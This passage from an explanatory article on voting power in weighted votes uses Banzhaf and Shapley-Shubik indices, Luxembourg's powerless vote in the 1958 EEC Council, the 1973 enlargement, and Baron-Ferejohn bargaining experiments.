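A party's average Banzhaf measure over all possible quotas equals its share of the weight. Luxembourg's measures at the 17 quotas add up to 1, so its average is 1/17, or 5.9%. Since it had no power at the eight even quotas, its average at the nine odd ones was 1/9, or 11.1%, almost twice its share of the votes.

The swings are larger for the party with 4 votes against three rivals with 32 each. Between quotas of 65 and 68, any three of the four parties can win, but no two can. The party is then pivotal for 3 of the 8 coalitions of its rivals, and so is each rival for the coalitions open to it. The full pattern is:

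| Quotas | Parties needed to win | Banzhaf measure of the party with 4 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | any one | 1/8 |
| 33–36 | any two | 3/8 |
| 65–68 | any three | 3/8 |
| 97–100 | all four | 1/8 |
| all others | depends only on the three rivals | 0 |

The party's power averages 4% over all 100 quotas, but at each quota it has either no power or as much as rivals eight times its size. Drawing only from quotas above one half gives the same average, because each quota from 51 to 100 gives the party the same power as its counterpart from 1 to 50.

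The same argument applies to the Shapley-Shubik index. In each order of joining, the parties ahead of the small party have a fixed total weight, so it is pivotal at h of the W quotas. Its expected index is therefore also h/W. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (Oren, Filmus and colleagues, 2014) mentions earlier research that drew the quota at random in this way and set limits on how far the index would vary.

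Zick and colleagues prove that a party's Shapley-Shubik index is highest when the quota equals the party's own weight, and therefore also at the counterpart of that quota. For the party with 4 votes, these quotas are 4 and 97. A quota of 97 requires unanimity and gives each of the four parties an index of 1/4. The party's Banzhaf measure, however, is higher at a quota of 67 (3/8) than at 97 (1/8).

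Finding the quota that minimises a party's power is harder. In simulations with 30 parties, Zick and colleagues found that, for the lightest 70–80% of parties, a quota one vote above the party's weight was often the worst or close to it. For the party with 4 votes, that quota is 5, and its counterpart is 96. The party's Shapley-Shubik index is zero at a quota of 96 and as high as possible at 97.

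A body normally uses the same quota for many decisions, so a party that is a dummy at that quota does not benefit from the power it would have at other quotas. The average is mainly useful for showing why a set of weights should not be judged by a single quota.

### How often random weights produce dummies

The examples so far use weights that people chose. Several researchers have asked how often dummies would occur if the weights were random. Barthélémy, Lepelley and Martin (2013) found the probability of a dummy "surprisingly high" in votes with few parties (*On the likelihood of dummy players in weighted majority games*).

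For three parties, the exact chances of a dummy follow from formulas in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019), which treats every division of the total weight among the parties as equally likely. A dummy can arise in two ways. One party may meet the quota alone, which makes it a dictator and the other two dummies. Alternatively, the two largest parties can win together but the largest and the smallest cannot, which leaves only the smallest without power. If the quota q is expressed as a fraction of the total weight, the chance of a dictator is 3(1 − q)². The chance that only the smallest party is a dummy is 3(2q − 1)² for quotas up to two thirds, and −15q² + 24q − 9 for higher quotas.

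| Quota | Chance of at least one dummy | Chance if no party meets the quota alone |
|---|---|---|
| just over 50% | 75% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 23% |
| two thirds | 67% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 69% |
| 90% | 48% | 46% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The best quota depends on whether we count divisions of the weight that make one party a dictator. If we do, a simple majority is as bad as any other quota, because one party has more than half of the weight in three quarters of all divisions. If we exclude them, a simple majority never produces a dummy, and the chance of one peaks at about 70% when the quota is near 77%. Unanimity never produces a dummy in either case, because it gives every party a veto.

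*Dummy Players and the Quota in Weighted Voting Games* (Barthélémy and Martin, 2021) notes that if no party has a majority alone, the three largest always have some power under a simple majority. With three parties there are therefore no dummies, but with four the smallest may be one. It is a dummy exactly when it and the largest party together have less than half of the weight. The two middle parties then have more than half, so any two of the three largest can win.

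The chance that some party is a dummy, with weight but no power, can be calculated from a formula by Boratyn and colleagues for the weights in order of size. With four parties and a simple majority, no party has a majority in half of all divisions of the weight, and a quarter of all divisions have a dummy but no majority party. The chance of a dummy when no party has a majority is therefore 50%. The same calculation for five parties gives 35/66, or about 53%. Barthélémy and Martin extended an earlier study of three to five parties to as many as 15 and found that the probability of a dummy remained very sensitive to the quota.

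These percentages depend heavily on what counts as equally likely. When researchers treat all weighted votes as equally likely, they usually mean that every list of weights is equally likely, but many different lists produce the same winning coalitions. Boratyn and colleagues count only five essentially different votes for three parties with a quota above one half, and 62 for five parties. The percentages would be different if each essentially different vote were equally likely instead.

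Treating all divisions as equally likely also produces very unequal weights. A split of 98, 1 and 1 among three parties is as likely as one of 40, 35 and 25, and on average the largest party has 61% of the weight, the second 28% and the smallest 11%. With six parties, the largest has 41% on average. In the 1958 Council, none of the six states had more than 24%, and three had the same weight, which almost never happens when weights are random. The approach does not show how common dummies are in real institutions, but Boratyn and colleagues argue that it is useful for designing rules before anyone knows the weights, as when founders write a company's rules without knowing who will own the shares.

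### What changes with many parties

Dummies should become rarer as the number of parties grows, because the others can then form many more totals and leave fewer wide gaps. Lionel Penrose made a stronger claim in 1952. He considered votes in which the quota stays at half of the total weight while more and more parties join, until each has only a tiny share. The ratio between any two parties' power should then approach the ratio between their weights. This is now called Penrose's limit theorem. It rests on an approximation for a party of weight w:

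**Banzhaf measure ≈ w × √(2 ÷ (π × the sum of all the squared weights))**

If this holds, a party with twice the weight of another has about twice the power, and no party is a dummy. But Penrose gave no rigorous proof, and *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (Lindner and Machover, 2003) shows that his conditions are not enough. Its counterexample has one light party and any number of heavier parties of equal weight.

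Suppose 101 parties have 100 votes each and one party has 99. The total is 10,199, so a majority is 5,100. Any 51 of the heavier parties have exactly that many votes. Fifty of them with the lighter party have 5,099 and lose, so the lighter party is a dummy although it has only one vote fewer than each of the others. If one more heavy party joins, the majority rises to 5,150. The lighter party can then complete a majority with any 51 of the others, so it has as much power as each of them. Each additional heavy party switches the lighter party between having no power and having equal power.

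Lindner and Machover prove the theorem for the Banzhaf measure when the weights are whole numbers with only a few different values, and the values that keep recurring have no common divisor greater than 1. Their counterexample breaks this condition because the only recurring value is 100. Luxembourg was powerless for a similar reason, since the other states' weights were all divisible by 2.

Lindner and Machover regard such cases as contrived exceptions and conjecture that the theorem holds with probability 1 when the weights are random. They also examined two voting rules for a European Union of 27 states. Under the rule in the Treaty of Nice, each state's share of power on the Banzhaf index was within about 10% of its share of the votes. Under an alternative with a quota closer to one half, it was within 1%.

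The quota matters less near the middle of its range than at the extremes. Zick and colleagues drew random weights between 1 and 40 for 20 parties and tracked the Shapley-Shubik index of a party with 23 votes as the quota changed. The index stayed close to the party's 5.2% share of the votes at quotas between roughly a quarter and three quarters of the total. In another example, where all 20 weights were between 23 and 36, the index of the second-largest party fluctuated much more.

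Oren and colleagues found a similar contrast when they distributed a large number of votes at random among parties with equal chances. The parties ended up with nearly equal weights, but at certain quotas far from one half, the weakest party's expected Shapley-Shubik index was only about half of an equal share. At quotas near one half, this disadvantage almost disappeared. Barthélémy and Martin also report that at high quotas, power did not clearly approach weight in the votes they studied, and that more parties would be needed to see whether it does.

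Adding small parties does not help them gain power if a few large parties keep their shares. Suppose three parties have 3,200 votes each and another 400 parties have 1 vote each. A majority is 5,001 of the 10,000 votes. Any two large parties have 6,400 votes, but one large party and all 400 small ones have only 3,600, so the small parties are all dummies. Splitting their votes among thousands of smaller parties would not change this. Penrose's theorem doesn't apply because it requires every party's share to become negligible, and each large party still has 32%.

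## Checking the rules in force: Luxembourg from 1958 to 1972

Under the rule requiring 12 of the 17 votes, Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome. But the Council of Ministers had several other voting rules, and it seldom used this one in its early years.

### The voting rules in the treaty

Article 148 of the treaty that founded the European Economic Community set out three rules for majority decisions. Unless the treaty provided otherwise, the Council decided by a majority of its members, so any four of the six states could pass a measure. Where the treaty called for a "qualified majority", the states cast weighted votes. Twelve votes were enough if the treaty required a proposal from the Commission; otherwise, they had to come from at least four states. Other articles required unanimity for some decisions. The original text of the treaty is in the online collection of the World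 Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO).

The four-state requirement changes the result for only one coalition, France, West Germany and Italy. These three have exactly 12 votes, so they win if 12 votes are enough. If they also need a fourth state, it can be Luxembourg or either of the other two small states. Luxembourg is pivotal only when it joins these three.

In *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, Mayer shows that an ordinary weighted vote, [10; 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1], has the same winning coalitions as the rule of 12 votes from four states. Under these weights, the three large states have 9 votes, one short of the quota of 10, and Luxembourg can supply the missing vote. Two large states with Belgium and the Netherlands have 10 votes and win without Luxembourg.

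The number of coalitions for which each state is pivotal, out of 32, depends heavily on the rule:

| State | 12 votes | 12 votes from at least four states | Any four states | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 6 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Luxembourg had as much power as France when any four states could decide. Its Banzhaf measure was 1/32 both under unanimity and under the rule requiring 12 votes from at least four states, but it could block far more under unanimity. Coleman's power to prevent action measures this as the share of winning coalitions that a state could defeat by switching to no. Luxembourg could have stopped every proposal that passed under unanimity, but only one of the 13 winning coalitions under the 12-vote rule.

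The four-state rule applied, for example, when the Council set the salaries of the Commission's members and the judges of the Court of Justice, because Article 154 did not require a Commission proposal. The later *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission* extended the rule to some decisions about coal and steel.

The treaty also set separate weights for the budget of the European Social Fund. France and West Germany had 32 votes each, Italy 20, Belgium 8, the Netherlands 7 and Luxembourg 1, and a decision needed 67 of the 100 votes. Luxembourg could change the outcome only if the other states in a coalition had exactly 66 votes, and no combination of them did. The closest totals were 64, for France and West Germany together, and 67, for either of them with Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg was therefore a dummy under this rule too.

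### How often the Council used weighted voting

The treaty introduced the common market in stages over twelve years. According to a 1973 article in Commercial Motor, a British trade magazine, most Council decisions had to be unanimous during the first two stages, from 1958 to the end of 1965. Some scholars make a stronger claim. Mayer says every country had a veto during these eight years, and Felsenthal and Machover say in *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers* that the treaty ruled out qualified majority voting until 1966.

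The treaty had exceptions. Article 7, also in the WIPO collection, let the Council make rules against nationality discrimination by a qualified majority vote on a Commission proposal, without any waiting period. After the first four years, Article 212 allowed the same procedure for changing the terms of employment of Community staff. So Luxembourg was already a dummy for a few decisions before 1966, and it would have been one for many more afterwards if the Council had followed the treaty as written.

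Luxembourg also had a veto over changes to Commission proposals, because Article 149 required the Council to be unanimous when it amended one. Suppose the Commission proposed a common rule for agriculture with an exemption for Luxembourg's farmers. The three large states could adopt or reject the proposal, but they could not delete the exemption without Luxembourg's consent. However, the Commission could still amend its own proposal until the Council acted on it, and the veto did not protect Luxembourg from a proposal it disliked from the start.

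The planned move to more majority voting in 1966 contributed to a crisis. France stopped attending Council meetings in 1965, partly over farm prices and the budgetary powers of the European Parliament. The six governments settled the dispute in Luxembourg in January 1966, at meetings chaired by the country's prime minister, Pierre Werner. *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, published by CVCE, a documentation centre on European integration, contains the text of their agreement. When a majority could decide on a Commission proposal but "very important interests" were at stake, the members would try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution all of them could accept. France added that in such cases discussion must continue until everyone agreed.

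The other five governments did not accept the French position. According to the text in Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament, all six merely noted that they disagreed about what should happen if they could not reach complete agreement. A British minister later told Parliament that the Compromise was "not a legal document" (Hansard, 1982). The formal voting rules stayed the same, so Luxembourg remained a dummy whenever 12 votes were enough.

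In practice, governments treated the Compromise as a right of veto. CVCE (2013) says they made unanimity the normal procedure, even on some minor issues, and Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) say that every member state had a veto until the mid-1980s. Historians disagree about whether this was a failure. *The Constitutional Crisis of 1965-1966 as the Genesis of Europe’s Political Order* argues that the Compromise founded a political order rather than starting a blockade. The Compromise covered majority decisions on Commission proposals, the main decisions in which Luxembourg's vote could not change the result. The informal veto therefore gave Luxembourg influence that the formal rule did not, but only as long as the other governments respected it.

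### The case that Luxembourg was not a dummy

Mayer argues that Luxembourg had power even when 12 votes were enough. One of his arguments treats the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) as a bloc. In his model, the three countries first decide by majority among themselves, then cast all 5 of their votes the same way in the Council. This turns the Council into a vote between four parties, [12; 5, 4, 4, 4], in which any three can win.

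Luxembourg's power is then the product of two numbers. The bloc is pivotal when exactly two of the three large states vote yes, which happens in 3 of 8 cases, or 0.375. Inside the bloc, Luxembourg is pivotal when Belgium and the Netherlands disagree, which happens in 2 of 4 cases, or 0.5. Multiplying these gives Luxembourg a Banzhaf measure of 0.1875, the same as Belgium and the Netherlands:

| State | Banzhaf, no bloc | Banzhaf, with bloc | Shapley-Shubik, no bloc | Shapley-Shubik, with bloc |
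|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 0.3125 | 0.375 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.10 |

Belgium and the Netherlands lose no power on the Banzhaf measure by including Luxembourg on equal terms. On the Shapley-Shubik index, each loses a third of its power, and Luxembourg gains exactly the total they lose. So whether Belgium and the Netherlands had a reason to accept such a pact depends on which kind of power they cared about.

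The result also depends on whether the bloc's members would actually have voted together. Mayer gives the example of West Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg, whose 11 votes are too few to pass a proposal. They still win in his model because the Netherlands, outvoted inside the bloc, must also vote yes. If the Netherlands votes no instead, the proposal fails whether or not Luxembourg supports it. All of Luxembourg's power in this model depends on the assumption that a larger partner will vote with the bloc after Luxembourg helps to outvote it.

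The bloc's internal rule also matters. Suppose the three countries used their treaty weights and required 4 of their 5 votes for a joint position. Belgium and the Netherlands would then both have to agree, and their agreement would be enough. Luxembourg would be a dummy inside the bloc, so it would have no power in the Council either.

There is good evidence that the Benelux countries cooperated closely, but little that they had a binding pact of this kind. They had a customs union, and in 1958 they signed a treaty for a full economic union. Article 233 of the EEC treaty allowed them to keep such arrangements but did not oblige them to vote together. *Le Luxembourg face aux traités de Rome* (Trausch, 1996) quotes the historian Jean Stengers, who found that the three countries cooperated remarkably closely on political matters in the late 1940s, although no text provided for it.

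Trausch also describes a case in which Luxembourg gave way to the other two. In 1955, Belgium and the Netherlands wanted to propose a new stage of European integration. Joseph Bech, Luxembourg's foreign minister, seems to have had little enthusiasm for a large common market or for more supranational authority, but he joined their proposal out of solidarity. This fits a bloc in which two members can bind the third. To support Mayer's figure, however, we would need cases in which Belgium or the Netherlands gave way after Luxembourg had sided with the other.

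His other calculation uses a measure called the position value. It assumes that pairs of states make contact one pair at a time, in random order, until a group of states linked directly or through others has enough votes to win. The two states whose contact completes the winning group share the credit equally. Suppose France has been in contact with West Germany and Belgium, and Belgium with Luxembourg. These four have 11 votes. If Luxembourg then makes contact with the Netherlands, the group has 13 votes and wins, so Luxembourg gets half the credit. Averaged over every order, Luxembourg's score is 0.10, compared with 0.15 for Belgium and 0.20 for France.

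We can learn little about Luxembourg's vote from this result. Mayer notes that when every pair of parties can communicate, the measure gives a positive score to any dummy unless one party is a dictator. Even a party with no votes can score well. For example, suppose A and B have 1 vote each, C has none, and the quota is 2. A and B can make contact directly or through C. In two of the six orders in which the three links can form, both of C's links form before the link between A and B, so the second of C's links completes the winning group. C receives half the credit each time, which gives it a score of 1/6, or 0.17. That is higher than Luxembourg's score.

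The measure could be useful if some states could reach each other only through Luxembourg, but in this calculation every state can contact every other directly. Werner's role in the 1966 talks is better evidence of influence through mediation. Luxembourg then held the Council's presidency, which rotated equally among the states every six months, regardless of their votes. Magnette and Nicolaïdis (2025) count this equal rotation among the three pillars of the Community's original balance, along with the weighted votes and the Commission's unifying role. A state can gain influence by chairing meetings even if it is a dummy in the voting.

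Felsenthal and Machover, who consider only the vote itself, conclude that Luxembourg was a dummy under qualified majority voting, but add that this "didn't matter all that much" because the Council rarely used the procedure. They are right about decisions that needed only 12 votes, regardless of Luxembourg's diplomacy. But Luxembourg had some power when the 12 votes had to come from four states, so their conclusion doesn't hold for all qualified majority voting. Mayer's best argument against calling Luxembourg a dummy is therefore the text of Article 148, an argument that requires no assumptions about pacts or communication.

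### Did the drafters know?

Felsenthal and Machover call the rule "a bit of a blunder", and Leech describes it as an apparent error. The record of the negotiations suggests it was not simply a mistake, because the negotiators' early aims would have left Luxembourg without power under any set of weights.

They started by deciding which groups of states should be able to block a decision. One large state together with Belgium or the Netherlands should be able to, but a large state with only Luxembourg's support should not. The three Benelux countries together should have no more blocking power than a single large state.

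Suppose a group of states is too weak to block a decision, and consider whether Luxembourg's support could ever make it strong enough:

- If the group is one large state, the negotiators did not want Luxembourg's support to be enough.
- If the group is Belgium and the Netherlands, adding Luxembourg gives the three Benelux countries, which were not supposed to be able to block either. The same is true if the group is only one of the two.
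- Any larger group includes a large state together with Belgium, the Netherlands or another large state, and can already block without Luxembourg.

Luxembourg therefore has no power to block a decision, and so no power to pass one. The three aims together made Luxembourg a dummy, whether or not the people who accepted them realized it.

The negotiators later considered a threshold of 13 votes, which would have let 5 votes block a measure. A large state had 4 votes, as did Belgium and the Netherlands together, so either could have blocked a measure with Luxembourg's help. Under the final threshold of 12, blocking took 6 votes, so Luxembourg lost this role. Since the negotiators discussed Luxembourg's part in blocking decisions, it is harder to believe that nobody thought about its vote. But there is no direct evidence that they knew its vote would never affect an outcome.

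The four-state requirement came from a dispute with the Netherlands. The Dutch opposed weighted votes, arguing that the Commission's right to make proposals already ensured objectivity. The other governments agreed to require the support of four states for decisions that did not start with a Commission proposal. Luxembourg gained some power from this compromise, although the compromise does not seem to have been made for Luxembourg's sake.

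The weights for the Social Fund make it less likely that anyone checked. There, too, raising the quota by one vote, to 68, would have given Luxembourg some power, because its single vote would have decided the outcome whenever just one of France and West Germany voted with Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The negotiators had no obvious reason to deny Luxembourg this role in a fund to which it contributed only 0.2%.

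Mayer asks why Luxembourg accepted a rule that gave it no power, and suggests that it either did not notice or expected to have a say through the Benelux countries. Trausch provides evidence for another explanation. Luxembourg had about 300,000 people in a planned market of 150 million, and its government did not expect to influence the general direction of policy. It concentrated on getting exemptions from the common rules where it considered its interests vital. Its delegates spoke only when the others asked them to or when a question directly concerned their country. An exemption in the treaty protects a small state no matter how the others vote, so a government with this strategy might not have examined its voting power closely.

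### The enlargement of 1973

Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the Community in 1973, and the Council adopted new weights. Under the amended Article 148, as given in EUR-Lex's *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, a measure proposed by the Commission needed 41 of 58 votes. The rule was [41; 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2], where the final 2 is Luxembourg's weight.

Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but it was no longer a dummy. It could now change the outcome if the other states in a coalition had 39 or 40 votes. No combination gives 39, but five give 40: the four large states together, and any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. With eight other members there are 256 possible coalitions, so Luxembourg's Banzhaf measure rose from zero to 5/256, or about 0.02. The other original members all lost power:

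| State | Share of votes, 1958 | Banzhaf measure, 1958 | Share of votes, 1973 | Banzhaf measure, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 23.5% | 0.3125 | 17.2% | 0.207 |
| Britain | – | – | 17.2% | 0.207 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8% | 0.1875 | 8.6% | 0.113 |
| Denmark, Ireland (each) | – | – | 5.2% | 0.082 |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0 | 3.4% | 0.020 |

In *Power and size*, Brams and Affuso (1976) call this the paradox of new members and give the Council as a real example. They published their calculations of Luxembourg's power nine years before the article that Leech credits with discovering that Luxembourg had none.

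Luxembourg still had very little power for its votes. It had two thirds as many votes as Denmark but was pivotal in only 5 coalitions, compared with Denmark's 21. The quota was again unfavorable to Luxembourg, which would have been pivotal in 16 coalitions with a quota of 40 votes and in 13 with a quota of 42.

The 1973 enlargement is not a pure case of the paradox, because the existing members' votes changed as well. Montero (2010), in *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers*, describes a stricter version in which a new member increases an existing member's power even though the old votes and the decision rule stay the same. This could have happened in the 1958 Council if a seventh state had joined with 1 vote and the quota had remained at 12. Luxembourg's vote matters only when the other members of a coalition have 11 votes, and they would have reached that total whenever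 the newcomer joined one of the six coalitions with 10. Luxembourg would then have been pivotal for 6 of 64 coalitions, giving it a measure of 0.094, while its share of the votes fell from 1/17 to 1/18. Researchers have since tested in laboratory experiments whether members can gain from an enlargement in this way.

The paradox also depends on which of the Council's rules we compare. For decisions without a Commission proposal, the 1973 rules required 41 votes from at least six states. Luxembourg was pivotal for eight of the 256 possible coalitions of the other states. Each of the eight had five members and would win only if Luxembourg joined. Four contained three large states plus Belgium and the Netherlands. They had 40 votes, so they needed both another vote and another state. The other four contained all four large states and one smaller one. They had enough votes but needed a sixth state.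 Luxembourg's Banzhaf measure was therefore 8/256, or 1/32, the same as under the four-state rule of 1958. Its Shapley-Shubik index fell slightly, from 0.0167 to 0.0159.

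## What parties without formal power obtain in bargaining

A dummy's vote never changes the outcome, but the dummy may still receive something when the parties divide money. The Shapley-Shubik index assigns it zero by assumption, because under one of the formula's standard axioms a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. We need to look at how the parties bargain to find out whether a dummy would actually receive nothing.

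### The Baron-Ferejohn model

In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn published what became the leading model of how a legislature divides a budget. Bargaining follows these steps:

1. A random draw picks one party, which proposes a division of the prize.
2. All the parties vote on the proposal as it stands, without amending it.
3. If the yes votes reach the quota, each party receives the share in the proposal and bargaining ends.
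4. If they fall short, the prize shrinks, which makes delay costly, and a new draw picks the next proposer.

Each party cares only about its own share. Many outcomes are possible if parties can reward or punish one another for earlier offers, so researchers usually assume that each party follows the same strategy in every round. A party then votes yes if the offer is at least as good as what it expects from another round. The proposer gives away as little of the prize as it can to get the votes it needs to reach the quota, and keeps the rest.

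In the earlier example [51; 34, 33, 30, 3], any two of the three large parties can win, and the party with 3 votes is a dummy. Suppose each party has a one in four chance of proposing, and leave out the cost of delay for now. Let *a* be the share each large party can expect before the proposer is drawn, and *d* the share the dummy can expect.

If a large party proposes, it needs one other large party, so it offers that party *a* and keeps 1 − *a*. It offers the dummy nothing because the dummy's votes are no use to it. If the dummy proposes, its own votes don't help either, so it must buy two large parties. It pays 2*a* and keeps 1 − 2*a*. The dummy's only income comes from its own proposals:

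**d = ¼ × (1 − 2a)**

The parties always divide the whole prize, so 3*a* + *d* = 1. Solving the two equations gives *a* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1. The dummy can expect 10% of the prize because it has a one in four chance of proposing and keeps 40% when it does.

Now suppose that only the three large parties may propose. Nobody has a reason to offer the dummy anything, so *d* = 0 and each large party expects a third. Since the votes and the quota are unchanged, the dummy loses its share only because it can no longer propose.

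More generally, if the dummy proposes with probability *p* and the large parties share the remaining chances equally, its expected share is:

**d = p ÷ (3 − 2p)**

With a 3% chance of proposing, in line with its votes, the dummy expects about 1% of the prize. With a 50% chance, it expects 25%. If only the dummy can propose, it takes everything. The large parties then accept next to nothing, because if they reject an offer, the next one also comes from the dummy.

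A dummy that can propose also gains when delay shrinks the prize, because the other parties then accept less. If every party is equally likely to propose, the dummy's expected share rises from 10% to about 12% when the prize loses a tenth of its value after each failed vote, and to 18% when it loses half.

### Luxembourg in the model

Montero applies the model to the 1958 Council, with equal chances of proposing and no penalty for delay. France, West Germany and Italy each expect 10/42 of the prize (23.8%), Belgium and the Netherlands each expect 5/42 (11.9%), and Luxembourg expects 2/42 (4.8%). When Luxembourg proposes, it needs the votes of either the three large states or two of them plus Belgium and the Netherlands. It must offer either group 30/42 in total, which leaves it 12/42. It has a one in six chance of proposing, so its expected share is 2/42.

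Luxembourg's expected share isn't far below its 5.9% of the votes, even though no other state ever offers it a share in return for its vote. Under the 1973 weights, Luxembourg is no longer a dummy, and its expected share rises to 6.3%. It proposes less often in the larger Council, but other states now sometimes need its vote.

These figures depend on Luxembourg taking a turn as proposer, which it could not do in the Council's most important decisions. Under the rule that made it a dummy, the proposal had to come from the Commission. Without that turn, Luxembourg's share in the model falls to zero unless the Commission chooses to include something for it. Montero herself says that bargaining over a fixed sum does not accurately describe the Council, which mostly made policy rather than dividing money.

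### How people divide the prize

Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, tested whether people bargain as the model assumes, using 160 students at the University of Nottingham. Groups of three or four divided 120 points by weighted voting, and the students earned 3 or 4 pence per point. Each student played ten periods, with new partners and often a different number of votes each time. In every round, each group member wrote a proposal, the computer picked one at random, and the group voted on it. A group that failed to agree within 20 rounds would have earned nothing, but every group agreed in time.

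The experiment compared three voting rules. Under [5; 3, 2, 2], no proposal could pass without the player with 3 votes, who therefore had a veto. Under [4; 3, 2, 2], any two players could win, so all three had equal power. The third rule, [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], added a new player with 1 vote. The table gives the average number of points that each kind of player earned:

| Rule | Player | Predicted | All ten periods | Last four periods |
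|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5; 3, 2, 2] | 3 votes | 118 | 69.5 | 78.7 |
| | 2 votes (each) | 1 | 25.2 | 20.6 |
| [4; 3, 2, 2] | 3 votes | 40 | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| | 2 votes (each) | 40 | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 3 votes | 44.75 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| | 2 votes (each) | 30.4 | 29.8 | 30.6 |
| | 1 vote | 14.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

None of these players was a dummy, but the player with 1 vote came close, because its vote mattered only when both players with 2 votes agreed and the player with 3 did not. In the predicted equilibrium, no other player makes it an offer, so all its income comes from its own proposals, as a dummy's would. It should propose a quarter of the time and keep 58 points when it does, for an average of 14.5 points.

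In practice, the right to propose was worth something to the weak player, but much less than the model predicts. The weak player earned about half the predicted amount. When it proposed and won with the two players it needed, it kept only 34 points on average. Proposers of every kind took less than predicted because the others held out for a more equal division.

The players with 2 votes under the veto rule show the opposite pattern. Each should earn almost nothing, because the player with a veto can wait and play one off against the other. But they still averaged more than 20 points at the end of the experiment. This might mean that people also give points to players with little power, and that a dummy would benefit as well.

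However, these players could block a proposal by refusing their offer, at least if the other weak player hadn't received a better one. In the last four periods they accepted only 8 of 19 offers of 40 points, although according to the model they should accept an offer of 2 points. A proposer who expects such refusals has to offer more. A dummy cannot block a proposal by refusing, so its share depends on what others give it voluntarily.

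### What fades with experience

Generosity of that kind became much rarer as the students gained experience. In the first period, 17 of the 48 groups split the points equally among all members, but only 2 did in the last period. Meanwhile, the number of groups that formed a minimal winning coalition and gave everyone else nothing rose from 17 to 43.

A player left out of such a coalition is in the same position as a dummy, since the proposal passes without its vote. But an ordinary player may be in the next coalition, while a dummy is left out whenever someone else proposes. If experienced players give nothing to someone whose vote they could have used, they have even less reason to give anything to someone whose vote they can never use.

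The new player earned about as much in the last four periods as over the whole experiment, but the sources of those earnings seem to have shifted. Agreements that gave all four players something made up 15% of games overall and 8% in the last four periods, while coalitions of the new player with the two players who had 2 votes rose from 12% to 19%. The rise in these coalitions made up for the decline in four-way agreements. A dummy's earnings would probably have fallen, because the coalitions needed the new player's vote and so would not have been open to a dummy.

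Other departures from the model lasted longer. Even in the last four periods, about half of the minimal winning coalitions under the equal-power rule split the points equally between their two members, whereas the model predicts that the proposer gets twice as much as its partner. The veto player's earnings rose at first but showed no further trend in the last four periods. Ten periods are too few to tell whether either pattern would persist over many more.

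*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* offers one explanation for equal splits inside a coalition. The 2025 study used three-player games under majority rule, some with a known order of proposers. In theory, a proposer who knows the order can exploit whichever partner has the worst prospects in later rounds. But if proposers are very unsure how others will reason, their best offer approaches an equal split with one partner. In the experiment, the first proposer's share did not depend on how predictable the order was, contrary to the theory. In an equal split of this kind, the third player gets nothing, as would a dummy.

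### Paying for votes that don't count

A dummy could also gain if other parties mistook its votes for power. In the textbook version of the Nassau County board, North Hempstead held 18% of the votes but was a dummy. Another board member who hadn't checked the arithmetic might have offered it a good deal for its support.

Researchers call this mistake "power illusion". Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019) tested for it in *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, using groups of five in the Baron-Ferejohn model. They changed the number of votes that players held while keeping their real power the same, so any difference in the results had to come from the votes. The number of votes affected bargaining at first, but this effect shrank or disappeared as players gained experience.

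In the conference version of the same study, Maaser, Traub and Paetzel (2017) drew a less cautious conclusion. They reported "strong evidence" of power illusion and advised anyone designing a weighted vote to take nominal power into account. Both conclusions can be right if the illusion is strong among beginners and fades with experience. A committee that meets only once may therefore give a dummy too large a share, a mistake that a committee meeting every week would probably learn to avoid.

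Results under the equal-power rule in the Nottingham experiment support the same conclusion. The player with 3 votes earned 41.4 points and the players with 2 votes earned 38.9, a difference that Drouvelis and colleagues did not find statistically significant. Players with 3 votes also did not demand more before accepting an offer. The weights were small enough that students could easily see that any two players would win. A dummy in a body with large, irregular weights, such as the International Monetary Fund, might benefit for longer from the illusion that its votes give it power.

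Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, point out that parties in parliamentary negotiations typically receive payoffs in proportion to their votes, whereas most bargaining models tie a party's payoff to its ability to form different majorities. This seems to contradict the results above, but proportional sharing among coalition partners would help a dummy only if it joined a coalition, and no coalition needs its votes to win.

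The bargaining procedure also affects earnings. In an earlier experiment, *Enlargement and the Balance of Power* (Montero, Sefton and Zhang, 2005) let any player make or amend a proposal at any time, and the first proposal to reach the quota passed. Average earnings were close to the players' Shapley values, and the strongest player earned more than under the Baron-Ferejohn procedure in two of the three games.

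The Shapley value of a dummy is zero, which makes sense if the other parties can amend its proposals before they vote. A turn to propose is then worth nothing to the dummy. Suppose the dummy in our four-party example offers two large parties 30% each and asks for 40% itself. Those two can amend the proposal to 50% each and pass it. Under the Baron-Ferejohn rules they can't amend it, so they must accept the offer or risk losing out when the next proposer is drawn.

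### Language models as bargainers

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with language models instead of people. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the models pay a dummy in a weighted vote. The closest experiments use equal votes, two players or no votes.

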